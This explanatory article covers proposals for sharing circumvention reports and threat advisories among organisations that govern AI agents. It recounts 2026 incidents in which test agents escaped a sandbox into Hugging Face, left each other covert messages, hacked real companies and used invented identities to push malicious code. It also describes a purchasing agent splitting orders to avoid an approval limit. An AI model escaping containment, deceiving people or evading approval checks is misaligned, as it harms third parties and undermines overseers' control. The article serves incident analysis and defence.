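# Sharing circumvention reports and threat advisories among organisations that govern AI agents

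## Why organisations that govern AI agents would pool what they know

Under proposals to share circumvention reports and threat advisories, organisations that build, deploy or oversee AI agents would tell one another how agents have got past the rules meant to constrain them, and what can be done about it. In late 2026, this practice is still mostly a proposal. It borrows from cybersecurity, where competing companies have long warned each other about attackers. The current proposals follow a series of incidents in summer 2026. Within about two weeks, three AI developers and a government testing body disclosed that agents in their tests had broken into outside companies or tried to deceive people there.

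### Agents, their governance and circumvention

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, memory and other systems. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. Because an agent can try another route when one fails, it can handle tasks that nobody has scripted, but its operator cannot list in advance everything it will do.

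Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, enforcing that decision and checking whether the enforcement worked. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to process claims. The insurer sets permissions so that the agent can read claim files but cannot open the payroll. Its policies add conditions, such as a ban on sending medical records to third parties. Software between the model and its tools checks each proposed action against those permissions and policies before the action runs, and holds any large payment until a member of staff approves it. A log records what the agent did so that an investigator can reconstruct events.

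Reid and colleagues point out that much of this resembles how companies already supervise employees. Companies give each role the least authority it needs, stop any one person from both starting and approving a serious action, and keep an audit trail. The comparison is imperfect because agents can act faster than a supervisor can follow, and an organisation may run many copies of one agent, all with the same flaw.

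Circumvention occurs when an agent, or someone manipulating it, gets past a rule, limit or safeguard meant to bind the agent. An agent may do this on its own because the forbidden route leads to the goal its operator set, or a person may get it to do so, for instance by planting instructions in a document the agent will read. It counts as circumvention whether or not it was intentional.

### The Hugging Face incident

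OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems before deciding which safeguards they need. It runs these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and switches off some of the protections in customers' versions so that the results show a model's full ability. In July 2026, agents escaped from such a sandbox and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

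OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account. Starting on 8 July, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software service inside the test environment and reached the internet. There they found login credentials that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they searched for answers to the test by running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taking further credentials and downloading four private code repositories.

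Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from end to end. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. The disclosure also described a problem that only a victim would have met. When staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines.

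The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its own research systems, which its staff did not at first connect with the news from Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. It had also come across OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account in its investigation. These few matching details were enough to show that the two companies were probably working on the same incident from opposite ends.

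OpenAI (2026) announced its part on 21 July and credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. That account fits the alert of 19 July but not the breach of Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. The incident also affected others outside OpenAI. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI listed four accounts on four other services that the agents had used, and undertook to notify the services' owners.

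OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some people at the company had seen early warning signs. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages in an internal service since May, and an internal team observed this, along with forbidden internet access, late that month. On 27 June, staff responding to another alert traced it to the same series of tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. After an outage on 4 July, security staff repaired the service and reported a flaw in it to its developer, JFrog. The leaders handling that response did not understand that the agents had built a message board, or what it meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Any scheme for sharing between organisations faces the same problem, because members can pass on only what they have recognised as worth sharing, and here the knowledge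 had not yet spread within one company.

### What other organisations found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

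Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a contractor, Irregular, had hosted the tests in an environment that was connected to the internet. The models could reach real companies without breaking out of anything, and they treated those companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but concedes that one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. Whether such a case counts as circumvention is debatable, because the limit meant to bind the models was missing.

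The same contractor, Irregular, had been testing models for other developers. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations. Meta then made its own disclosure, on 5 August according to a letter to the company from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given a model internet access. Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

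Google had known about the hacks since July, according to *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026). It had made sure that the three companies knew but had not told the public, on the grounds that the model had done no harm and had stopped once it was clear that the target was real. That may be a fair judgement about the victims, but it doesn't account for the other developers who were sending models to the same contractor and had no reason yet to suspect the test environment.

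The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its own disclosure on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing, AISI informed GitHub, where most of this activity took place, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had approached.

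AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so this was not a sandbox escape either. But as in OpenAI's case, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to Fortune, OpenAI first disclosed its own agents' message board on 5 August, a week after AISI's runs had ended. OpenAI had published nothing before the runs ended that would have prompted AISI to look for such messages, though nobody can say whether AISI would have set up its test differently had it known about OpenAI's case.

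More cases came out in the autumn, and developers did not report all of them. Willison describes how four outside researchers discovered in September that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then examined its own sites and in October reported unauthorised edits by such agents, apparently starting in May. Like Anthropic in July, it found the traces because someone else's disclosure had given it a reason to search. These two cases are the best evidence from these months that sharing information has practical value, though both disclosures were public and nobody had organised the sharing. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of September 2026, concludes that existing reporting laws do not reliably turn such incidents into safety improvements across the industry.

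### The practice being borrowed

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that helps a defender recognise or prevent an attack. Examples include the internet addresses an attacker uses, the fingerprint of a malicious file and the weakness it exploits. A bank that has fought off an intrusion can pass these details to other banks, which then search their own systems for the same traces. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared information of this sort on 20 July. An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a standing body that organises the exchange for one industry. Members submit what they have seen, and analysts at the centre compare the submissions, remove the sender's name where necessary and warn all members. The US government encouraged industries to set up such centres in a 1998 presidential directive, and financial firms founded one of the earliest the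 following year. Other sectors, including energy, health care and aviation, also have them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that a coalition of technology companies has proposed a similar exchange for incidents with AI agents and is counting on this habit of sharing to bring members in.

### The basic idea and the possible members

The same idea applies to agents. A threat that one organisation has seen may reach another, and each sees only part of it. Different organisations run agents on the same few models, so a weakness in one model is present wherever that model is used. They also share contractors, code registries and cloud services, as the Irregular cases showed. Many of them buy their agents ready-made. Reid and colleagues observe that companies can now procure agents without technical expertise, which leaves them poorly equipped to find flaws on their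 own.

It is unclear how far the summer's events apply to such companies. Nearly all the agents involved were running in tests, with some safeguards removed, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use. An insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims faces other problems, such as customers who try to talk the agent into a payout, and a developer's test records will contain little about these problems.

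The draft that Axios describes invites AI developers, organisations that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, with government agencies as observers. Each would contribute different knowledge. A developer has the records of a model's training and testing, and can change the model. A deployer knows how an agent behaves with real customers and real permissions. Cloud and tool providers can observe activity across many customers at once; the public registry that received the malicious package in Anthropic's case removed it automatically, long before Anthropic knew the package existed. Researchers can investigate things a company might prefer not to, or work at its invitation, as METR and Redwood Research did for OpenAI. Public bodies may run their own tests, as AISI did when it learned something about Anthropic's model that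 Anthropic needed to know.

Some of the most useful evidence came from people who did not run the agents involved. Hugging Face held the intruders' log because it was the victim, and the person who rejected the malicious code in AISI's test maintained an open-source project.

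## Circumvention reports, incidents, near misses and advisories

When an agent gets past a rule, a company with similar agents needs to know whether its own could do the same, while a business partner needs to know whether the event affected its data. Proposals for sharing this information therefore distinguish several kinds of notice.

### A purchasing agent and an approval limit

A manufacturer lets an AI agent order supplies. A manager must approve any order above £5,000, and software checks each order against that limit before it goes out. The agent's instructions include the limit. On 3 March the head of production asks the agent for 30 sensors by Friday. They cost £13,500, and the approving manager is away until Monday. Within twenty minutes the agent places three orders of ten sensors each with the same supplier. Each order comes to £4,500 and passes the check. Two weeks later a clerk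 in accounts notices three near-identical invoices. The company needed the sensors and the supplier is genuine, but by splitting the order the agent lost the company £675, the 5% discount on orders above £10,000.

People split purchases to get around spending limits long before agents existed. US government guidance on purchase cards, *14-5. Split Purchases*, prohibits cardholders from deliberately dividing a known requirement to stay within their limit. The requirement is the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase, so someone who buys ten sensors each time a machine fails has not split a purchase. An investigator therefore has to establish that the agent knew it needed 30 sensors when it ordered the first ten, because the three orders alone do not prove a split purchase.

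*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls a closely related problem a cumulative sum violation. In its example, an agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the per-purchase limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. Software that examines each purchase separately cannot detect this. The manufacturer's case is harder to judge because the company had no written limit on the total, only a rule evidently meant to ensure that a manager saw large purchases.

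### What each notice is for

A circumvention report describes, in general terms, the technique an agent used to get past a rule, along with which of the agent's abilities the technique depends on and what others can do about it. The manufacturer's report would describe how an agent divided related purchases to stay under an approval limit. It would not need to name the supplier, because the name doesn't help another company protect itself.

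An incident notice covers a single event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred. It records when somebody discovered the event, which systems it affected and whether it is over. How much harm counts as an incident depends on the definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD definition covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and harm to property, communities or the environment. An overpayment of £675 is harm to property only if the definition is read broadly, and accepting every loss of that size would overwhelm a pool's analysts.

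In a near miss, harm was possible but did not happen. If the clerk had spotted the three orders in time to cancel them, the manufacturer would have lost nothing, but its check would have been just as weak. The OECD's related term, hazard, is broader and covers any circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a badly designed check that no agent has yet bypassed.

These all differ from a software vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. Security specialists list such flaws in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and whoever maintains the program issues a fix. The categories can overlap. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data from the assistant, has a CVE number, and Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The manufacturer has no such flaw to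 report, because its software correctly compared every order with £5,000.

A risk signal is a claim about how serious or likely a danger is and whether it is growing. It may rest on many small observations, none of which would justify an incident notice on its own. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve kinds of trace that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. It gives a high rating to signs that a system is doing far more than its task requires, and a low rating to activity that continues for days at an inhuman pace, because such activity is easy to imitate. Since the evidence varies so much in quality, the sender of a risk signal has to state how confident they are in it.

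A threat advisory describes a danger and recommends how recipients should respond. Its writer has usually compared several reports and signals and concluded that the danger is general enough to justify a warning.

An organisation issues a policy update to announce that it has added, changed or withdrawn a rule for its own agents. In an attestation, the organisation or an outside checker vouches that those agents followed their rules during a stated period.

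### The five message types in RFC-0004

The company AEGIS Operations publishes AEGIS, a set of specifications for governing AI agents. The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0004* (2026), final since March 2026, defines five types of message that organisations' systems can exchange and lists the fields each must contain. A common wrapper identifies the sender and carries a signature and a sequence number. The specification mostly leaves the fields unexplained, so the questions here are based on a plain reading of the field names. The manufacturer's answers appear alongside.

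| Message | Field | Question it answers | The manufacturer's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention report | `technique_id` | Which technique is this? | Catalogue number for order splitting |
| | `category` | What kind of circumvention is it? | Avoiding a spending limit |
| | `severity` | How serious could it be elsewhere? | Medium |
| | `description` | What happens, in general terms? | Agent divides one purchase so that no order needs approval |
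| | `affected_capabilities` | Which of an agent's abilities does it involve? | Placing orders |
| | `recommended_mitigations` | What should others do? | Apply the limit to the total of related orders |
| Incident notice | `incident_id` | Which event is this? | Purchasing incident 31 |
| | `category` | What kind of event was it? | Spending without approval |
| | `severity` | How serious was it here? | Low |
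| | `detected_at` | When did somebody notice? | 17 March, 10:40 |
| | `affected_systems` | What did it affect? | Ordering system and one supplier account |
| | `containment_status` | Is it still going on? | Contained; agent can no longer place orders |
| | `public_ioc_refs` (optional) | Are there published traces to search for? | None |
| Risk signal | `risk_category` | What is the danger? | Agents avoiding approval limits |
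| | `severity` | How bad could it be? | Medium |
| | `confidence` | How sure is the sender, from 0 to 1? | 0.6 |
| | `trend` | Is it rising, stable or falling? | Rising |
| | `evidence_refs` | What is the claim based on? | Records of three divided orders since January |
| Policy update | `policy_id` | Which rule has changed? | Purchasing rule 7 |
| | `policy_set_version` | Which edition of the rules is this? | 4.3 |
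| | `change_type` | Is the rule new, changed, being phased out or revoked? | Changed |
| | `effective_at` | When does the change apply? | 20 March, 09:00 |
| | `summary` | What is the change in brief? | Limit now covers related orders together |
| | `policy_diff` | Which words have changed? | "Per order" becomes "in total for one need within seven days" |
| Attestation | `node_id` | Whose system is this about? | The manufacturer's |
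| | `aegis_version` | Which version of AEGIS does it run? | 1.0 |
| | `policy_set_hash` | Exactly which rules were in force? | Digital fingerprint of edition 4.3 |
| | `audit_window_start` | When does the period checked begin? | 1 April |
| | `audit_window_end` | When does it end? | 30 April |
| | `attestation_result` | Did the system pass, fail or partly pass? | Pass |

The manufacturer rates the technique as more serious than its own incident because a company with larger orders could lose far more. Its policy update does not oblige other organisations to change their rules. Under AEGIS's *Article VIII — Collective Defense*, shared messages are advice, and each organisation makes its own decisions.

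The format has no message type for near misses or threat advisories. A company could send a near miss as a circumvention report or a risk signal, but recipients could not then count near misses separately. The circumvention report also has no required field for the model involved or for whether an outsider manipulated the agent. A sender can include both in the description, but software can search a description less easily than a dedicated field.

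Attestations vary in how much they prove. The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0018* (2026), a draft from April, sets out three levels. At the lowest, an organisation declares its own compliance, which proves only that it made the claim. At the middle, another member of the network checks a sample of at least ten records against what the agent was supposed to be able to do. The highest adds repeat checks, weekly by default. Of the fields that the draft says attestations already contain, only the AEGIS version is also in RFC-0004's list. RFC-0004's criterion of success is that any two members can exchange all five message types without first negotiating the format. The publisher will have to reconcile the two lists before attestations can meet that criterion.

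### Recording what an agent did

A report on a harmful chatbot answer may need only the prompt and the answer. A similar report on the purchasing agent would show three ordinary orders. The evidence is in the sequence of events, in which the agent received a request for 30 sensors, learned that the manager was away and then ordered three times. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that reports on agents need their own format for this reason. An agent combines tools and data sources as it works, so the conditions that led to an incident may never have arisen in testing.

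Two of the paper's authors edited it and compared agents with other AI systems. The other 23 are experts from universities and companies who contributed within their own fields and do not necessarily endorse every part. The list, which the authors call preliminary, is based on expert judgement rather than an experiment. It is meant for security incidents, in which an attacker compromises an agent, but the authors think their way of describing agents could also work for cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

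The list centres on the agent's trajectory, its whole path from the first instruction to the outcome. To reconstruct it, an organisation has to keep tamper-resistant records of the messages between agent and user, the model's written reasoning and the information available to the model at each step. The manufacturer could then see whether its agent had mentioned the approval limit before splitting the order.

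Memory needs separate treatment because it can outlast a task. Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of what the agent read and changed and where the data came from, along with a full copy of the memory if the agent can write to it. EU law requires certain logs to be kept for six months, but they warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that built up slowly. If the purchasing agent had saved a note from an earlier task that small orders go through faster, that note would help to explain the behaviour, and deleting it would be part of the remedy.

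For tools and autonomy, the list includes both what the design allowed and what happened. The log should show which tools the agent could have used, which it did use, what it sent to them and what came back. Autonomy can also differ between design and practice. The manufacturer meant its agent to spend up to £5,000 without asking anyone, but the agent could spend any amount in instalments.

Delegation concerns who started a task and whose permissions the agent used. If the agent ordered through the head of production's account, an investigator who saw only the orders might conclude that a person had split them. When several agents work together, the record should also show which ones took part and what messages they exchanged, because each can behave as intended while their combined actions cause a problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing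 agents that learn to split a budget so that neither reaches its own limit. Either agent's log might look normal on its own.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into system factors, which stay with an agent wherever it runs, and contextual factors, which depend on the task and its surroundings. Training and standing instructions are system factors, while a faulty tool or a web page with planted instructions is a contextual factor. They add a category of cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, but do not claim that agents think as people do. In the purchasing case, an instruction to put deadlines first would be a system factor and the manager's absence a contextual one. The agent's cognitive error was to treat the limit as a number to stay below rather than a reason to consult somebody.

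Pustozerova and colleagues describe this earlier framework as one for non-security incidents. Their own list adds memory access, delegation and communication between agents, which help trace an attack to its source. But the main case study in Ezell and colleagues is EchoLeak, a security flaw, so the division between security and non-security incidents is not strict. Public advisories about EchoLeak described what happened but left out what an investigator would need to explain why the assistant followed the email's instructions. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that a report give the exact model and system version, the tools and, where possible, a redacted log. The developer should keep the complete log and a history of changes to the system for investigators.

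Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which entries should be compulsory, how much activity before and after an incident to log, and how to document autonomy. For a pool of reports, the most important open question is how to tell whether an incident could also happen elsewhere. If the purchasing agent split the order because of something in the model, every company using that model has reason to check. If the cause is software that examines orders one at a time, the warning should go to everyone with such software, whatever their model. The manufacturer could repeat the task with a different model, but agents do not behave the same way every time, so a single repetition would prove little. Until somebody identifies the cause, recipients have to guess whether the report applies to them.

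### Cases at the edge of the definitions

Suppose the agent had submitted one order for £13,500, the check had blocked it, and the agent had waited until Monday. The rule would have worked, and the company would have little to share. Under RFC-0004, such a block goes into the organisation's own audit log. If the agent had instead responded by splitting the order, and a second check had caught the split, the company would have a near miss. It would also have good reason to send a circumvention report, because other companies may not have the second check.

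In Anthropic's tests, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations, so these were incidents whether or not the models believed their targets were simulated. It is hard to establish what a model believed. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. In September, the company reported that the model had met clear evidence that it was on the real internet and had acted consistently with knowing this. When researchers edited the record of the run to make the evidence plainer, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Classification should therefore not depend on what an agent says it believed. A report can record that statement alongside what the operator told the agent, what evidence the agent met and what it did next.

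The same three orders could result from hidden text on a supplier's website or from the agent's own attempt to meet a deadline. Both count as circumvention, but they call for different responses. In the first case the manufacturer should control what its agent reads and warn the supplier's other customers, and in the second it should change the check or the agent's instructions. Alternatively, the head of production may have told the agent to keep each order under £5,000, in which case a person used the agent to get past the rule. Pustozerova and colleagues note that whether a dangerous instruction from an authorised user makes a security incident depends on the threat model, meaning whom the organisation was trying to guard against.

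If the manufacturer's security staff had induced the agent to split an order in a test copy of the ordering system, there would have been no incident, because no money would have changed hands. A circumvention report marked as a test result would still be useful, because the technique works. But permission to run a test has limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Mythos 5's actions in AISI's test as unauthorised, even though AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI could not consent on behalf of the strangers the model approached online.

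The purchasing case is hard to classify because the software permitted every step. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers authorised requests from authorised users that still lead to a policy breach, such as when an agent shares a folder that contains one restricted document. In such cases, the model lacks access to the fact that makes the action wrong. The purchasing agent had the relevant facts, the limit and the full quantity, so it is more reasonable to call the event circumvention.

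A definition that depends on a rule's purpose could cover every bad result. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident from December 2025 in which a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. This was an incident, but it was circumvention only if a rule was meant to prevent the deletion. A sensible test is whether the organisation already had a rule whose purpose its staff would recognise, and whether the agent defeated that purpose. The manufacturer's approval rule meets this test even though the loss was tiny.

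Reid and colleagues describe another purchasing agent that spent too much, for a different reason. Its owner lowered its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasted several days. The agent had checked its authority only at the start and closed a deal above the new limit. This fits the definition of circumvention, because the owner intended the lower limit to bind the agent. But a vulnerability report would serve other companies better than a circumvention report, because it would describe the fault in the access system, which they can test for and repair.

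### The advisory

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a standard for security alerts about AI agents. They start from a list by the US standards agency NIST, which covers affected platforms, estimated impact, severity, possible mitigations, references and details of the alert itself. They add how far the agent acted without human help and the exact models involved, because they found that current alerts often name a product without its version. They also prioritise descriptions of behaviour over internet addresses and similar traces, which an attacker can change quickly. The report is about agents that carry out cyberattacks, but its advice also suits the purchasing case, where other companies can look only for the pattern of orders.

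Suppose that two other members of an exchange have reported similar cases. The exchange could then send out the following:

> **Advisory 14, issued 2 April: Purchasing agents may divide orders to avoid approval limits.** Severity: medium. Three members report that their purchasing agents divided a single purchase into several orders, each small enough to go through without a person's approval. In two cases the agent did this on its own initiative, and the third member is still investigating. Known losses are below £1,000, but the same behaviour could defeat limits on much larger sums. Members may be affected if their software checks each order separately. Changing models may not solve the problem, because the cases involved two models from different developers; the attached reports give the exact versions. Within seven days, members should apply approval limits to the total of all orders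 for the same need. They should also explain to their agents that the limit is there so that a person can review large purchases, and name a deputy for when the usual approver is away. Members should search the last three months' orders for groups that together exceed a limit. Those that find any should save the agent's full record before changing its settings, and report the case to the exchange. We do not yet know how often this happens or whether other models behave in the same way.

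The seven-day period is a compromise. An agent could more easily wait out a shorter period, and a longer one would send more routine repeat purchases to a manager.

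## A federation of peers

In a federation, each organisation runs its own node, a server that sends and receives reports. The manufacturer would send its report on split orders straight to its peers. No central exchange would compare three members' reports before warning everyone else, as one would for Advisory 14. A hospital that also buys supplies through an AI agent would have to work out for itself whether to believe the report and whether to change anything.

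Members of a federation for circumvention reports only exchange messages in a common format, and each keeps its own agents, records and rules. In computing, "federation" often covers more than this. OGC, a standards body for geographic data, describes a federation as a set of organisations that want to collaborate more closely than they could by sharing documents on a website (OGC, 2021). They agree on which services and resources to share, who can use them and which joint policies apply.

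The name can also be confused with two other ideas. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its several owners, and it produces a model rather than warnings. "Federated governance", as Reid and colleagues use the term, is a setting where several organisations' agents work in one environment, such as a marketplace, under rules that bind every participant. They place it between singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent, and open environments, where no central authority exists. The manufacturer and the hospital can exchange reports even if their agents never work in the same environment, and a marketplace could hold its members' agents to strict rules without telling one member how another's agent had broken them.

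### The AEGIS Governance Federation Network

The most explicit design for such a federation is the AEGIS Governance Federation Network, or GFN-1, which belongs to the same set of specifications as RFC-0004. AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS FAQ* (2026) presents it as the last of three stages of adoption. An organisation first installs a gateway that checks its agents' actions, then installs the full governance software, and finally connects that software to other organisations. Under AEGIS's Article VIII, the software must be able to join a federation, but its operator chooses which kinds of message to publish and accept and which peers to recognise.

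AEGIS is a small initiative. Tannenbaum (2026), in *RFC-0016*, used "sole-maintainer authority" to waive the comment period for a draft specification until the initiative has a community of contributors. That draft, dated 30 March, listed the machine-readable instructions for joining the federation as still to be written. The AEGIS Initiative's FAQ suggests that companies, cloud providers, AI laboratories, government agencies and security organisations might take part, but names no participants. AEGIS Initiative's *Governance Data*, a portal for machine-readable files, offers a live demonstration of the software that governs a single organisation's agents, but lists no federation members. There is no public sign that any network runs on GFN-1, so one can judge the design only by its rules.

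### How a report travels

The manufacturer's node first puts the report into the common wrapper. It adds the time, the manufacturer's identifier and the next number in its series of circumvention reports, say 17. It adds a hash, a short fingerprint of the report that stops matching if anyone alters the text. Then it signs the message with a private key, a number that only the manufacturer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer publishes under its identifier.

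When the message arrives, the hospital's node runs the checks that RFC-0004 requires:

1. The signature must match the manufacturer's public key, and the key must still be valid.
2. The time on the message must be within five minutes of the hospital's own clock, unless the hospital has set a different limit. This stops an attacker from recording a message and sending it again next week as if it were new.
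3. The sequence number must follow the last one. If the hospital has reports 15 and 17, its node knows that 16 is missing and can ask for it.
4. The hospital must not already have a message with the same identifier from the same publisher.

Under Article VIII, the node rejects and logs a message that fails any check.

The time limit can conflict with the request for missing messages. Suppose the hospital's node has been offline for an hour. The reports it asks for will be more than five minutes old, so a node that applied the rule literally would reject them. The AEGIS Initiative's draft on attestations supports the literal reading, since it has the node compare the message's time with its own clock when it takes the message in. RFC-0004 leaves open whether to define a standard procedure for requesting missing messages, but any such procedure would need to exempt old messages from the limit.

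These checks show only that somebody with the manufacturer's key signed the report recently and that nobody has altered the text. A signed report full of errors would pass them as easily as an accurate one.

The hospital's node therefore checks the publisher's rank next. If the manufacturer ranks high enough, the node automatically accepts the report and includes it in the hospital's own risk assessment. Otherwise, the report stays in quarantine until a staff member reviews it. In either case, the hospital decides for itself what to do.

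That does not guarantee that a person makes the decision. The hospital might have configured its software to raise the risk rating of a purchase whenever a trusted peer reports a problem with purchasing agents. The software could then hold the hospital agent's next order for approval before anyone had read the manufacturer's report. The hospital keeps its authority because it chose those settings, but a false report from a trusted peer could still disrupt its work.

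### Publisher trust

Article VIII bases trust in a publisher on five factors: baseline identity class, historical accuracy, signal quality, audit posture and federation reputation. It does not define them, but on a plain reading they cover how well established the publisher's identity is, how often its earlier reports proved correct, how useful those reports were, how well it keeps and checks its own records, and what its peers think of it. Article VIII also gives no weights for combining the factors, and RFC-0004 refers to GFN-1 for the formula and the cut-offs.

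A publisher also has an authority class, separate from its score. Nodes automatically take in high-trust messages from verified publishers in classes L1 and L2. If the class and the score call for different treatment, the stricter treatment applies. For example, if a manufacturer in class L2 had often been wrong, its reports would go into quarantine despite its class. This guards against a publisher that has a high class but has become careless, though it gives staff more reports to review.

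Trust fades when a publisher goes quiet. RFC-0004 quotes GFN-1's formula for this:

T_decayed = T × e^(−λt), with λ = 0.01

Here T is the score before the silence, t is the length of the silence and e is about 2.718. RFC-0004 does not give a unit for t, so two nodes could choose different units and treat the same publisher very differently. If t is in days, a score halves in about 69 days, and a score of 0.9 falls to about 0.15 after 180 days. If t is in hours, 0.9 falls to 0.17 after one quiet week. If t is in weeks, 0.9 is still about 0.70 after 180 days. Article VIII gives the example of a publisher whose position has become uncertain after six months' silence, which makes hours implausible but does not decide between days and weeks.

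### Why a good record cannot excuse a detected threat

AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Trust Model & Actor Reputation* (2026), an older AEGIS document last updated on 6 March, gives trust scores to the users, services and language models that request actions, rather than to the organisations that publish reports. Each score is a weighted average of four parts: how well the node can verify the actor's identity (30%), the success rate of the actor's recent actions (40%), other nodes' opinions (20%) and cryptographic proof (10%). An employee who scores 0.8, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.8 on these gets 0.87 overall. The score also decays, but with a stated half-life of 180 days. Over that period, an inactive actor's score would fall from 0.9 to about 0.45, compared with 0.15 under GFN-1's formula if time is counted in days.

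If an actor's score is 0.9 or above, the software halves the estimated risk of each of its requests and never refers one to a person. An attacker who takes over an agent that has behaved well for a year inherits its record and the lenient treatment that comes with it.

An earlier version of RFC-0004 also relied on a single score. Mattijs Moens, the founder of Sovereign Shield, identified the flaw in a review on 15 March, and the final version separates two mechanisms. One checks for evidence of a threat, such as a policy violation or a failed identity check, and either blocks the agent or lets it pass. The other tracks the agent's reputation over time, and a good reputation can earn it faster approvals and more autonomy. The threat detector cannot read the reputation score, so a good record cannot lift a block. RFC-0004 argues that adjusting the old formula would not have been enough, because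 as long as one number represents both threat and reputation, a good enough record can outweigh some evidence of an attack.

The separation helps only once the detector has flagged a problem. Until then, a hijacked agent with a reputation of 0.8 or more keeps its extra autonomy. Publisher trust is another separate score, and RFC-0004 forbids nodes from applying it to agents. A hospital with an excellent record of accurate reports may still be running an agent that was recently hijacked.

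### Attestations and the publisher's own records

One of the five factors, audit posture, requires evidence of how a publisher runs its own agents, which attestations could supply. Under the AEGIS Initiative's draft, an organisation that wants more than a self-declaration needs a sponsor. The sponsor is an established member that vouches for the organisation and loses trust itself if the organisation later breaks the rules. An issuing node then runs twelve checks, one of which compares a sample of the applicant's records with its agents' declared abilities. The sample is 1% of the records, with a minimum of ten and a maximum of 1,000.

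The records come from the applicant's own server and carry its own signature. The draft requires the sample to include records from both the beginning and the end of the period, which would expose some crude omissions but not agent actions that the applicant's software never logged. The manufacturer's three orders would also pass this comparison, because its agent was allowed to place orders.

The draft fee structure also gives issuers an incentive to pass applicants. AEGIS intends attestation fees to be the federation's main source of income, and an organisation pays only after it has passed, so an issuer that fails many applicants would bring in less. The fee structure is not settled, and charging for each check, whatever the result, would reduce this incentive.

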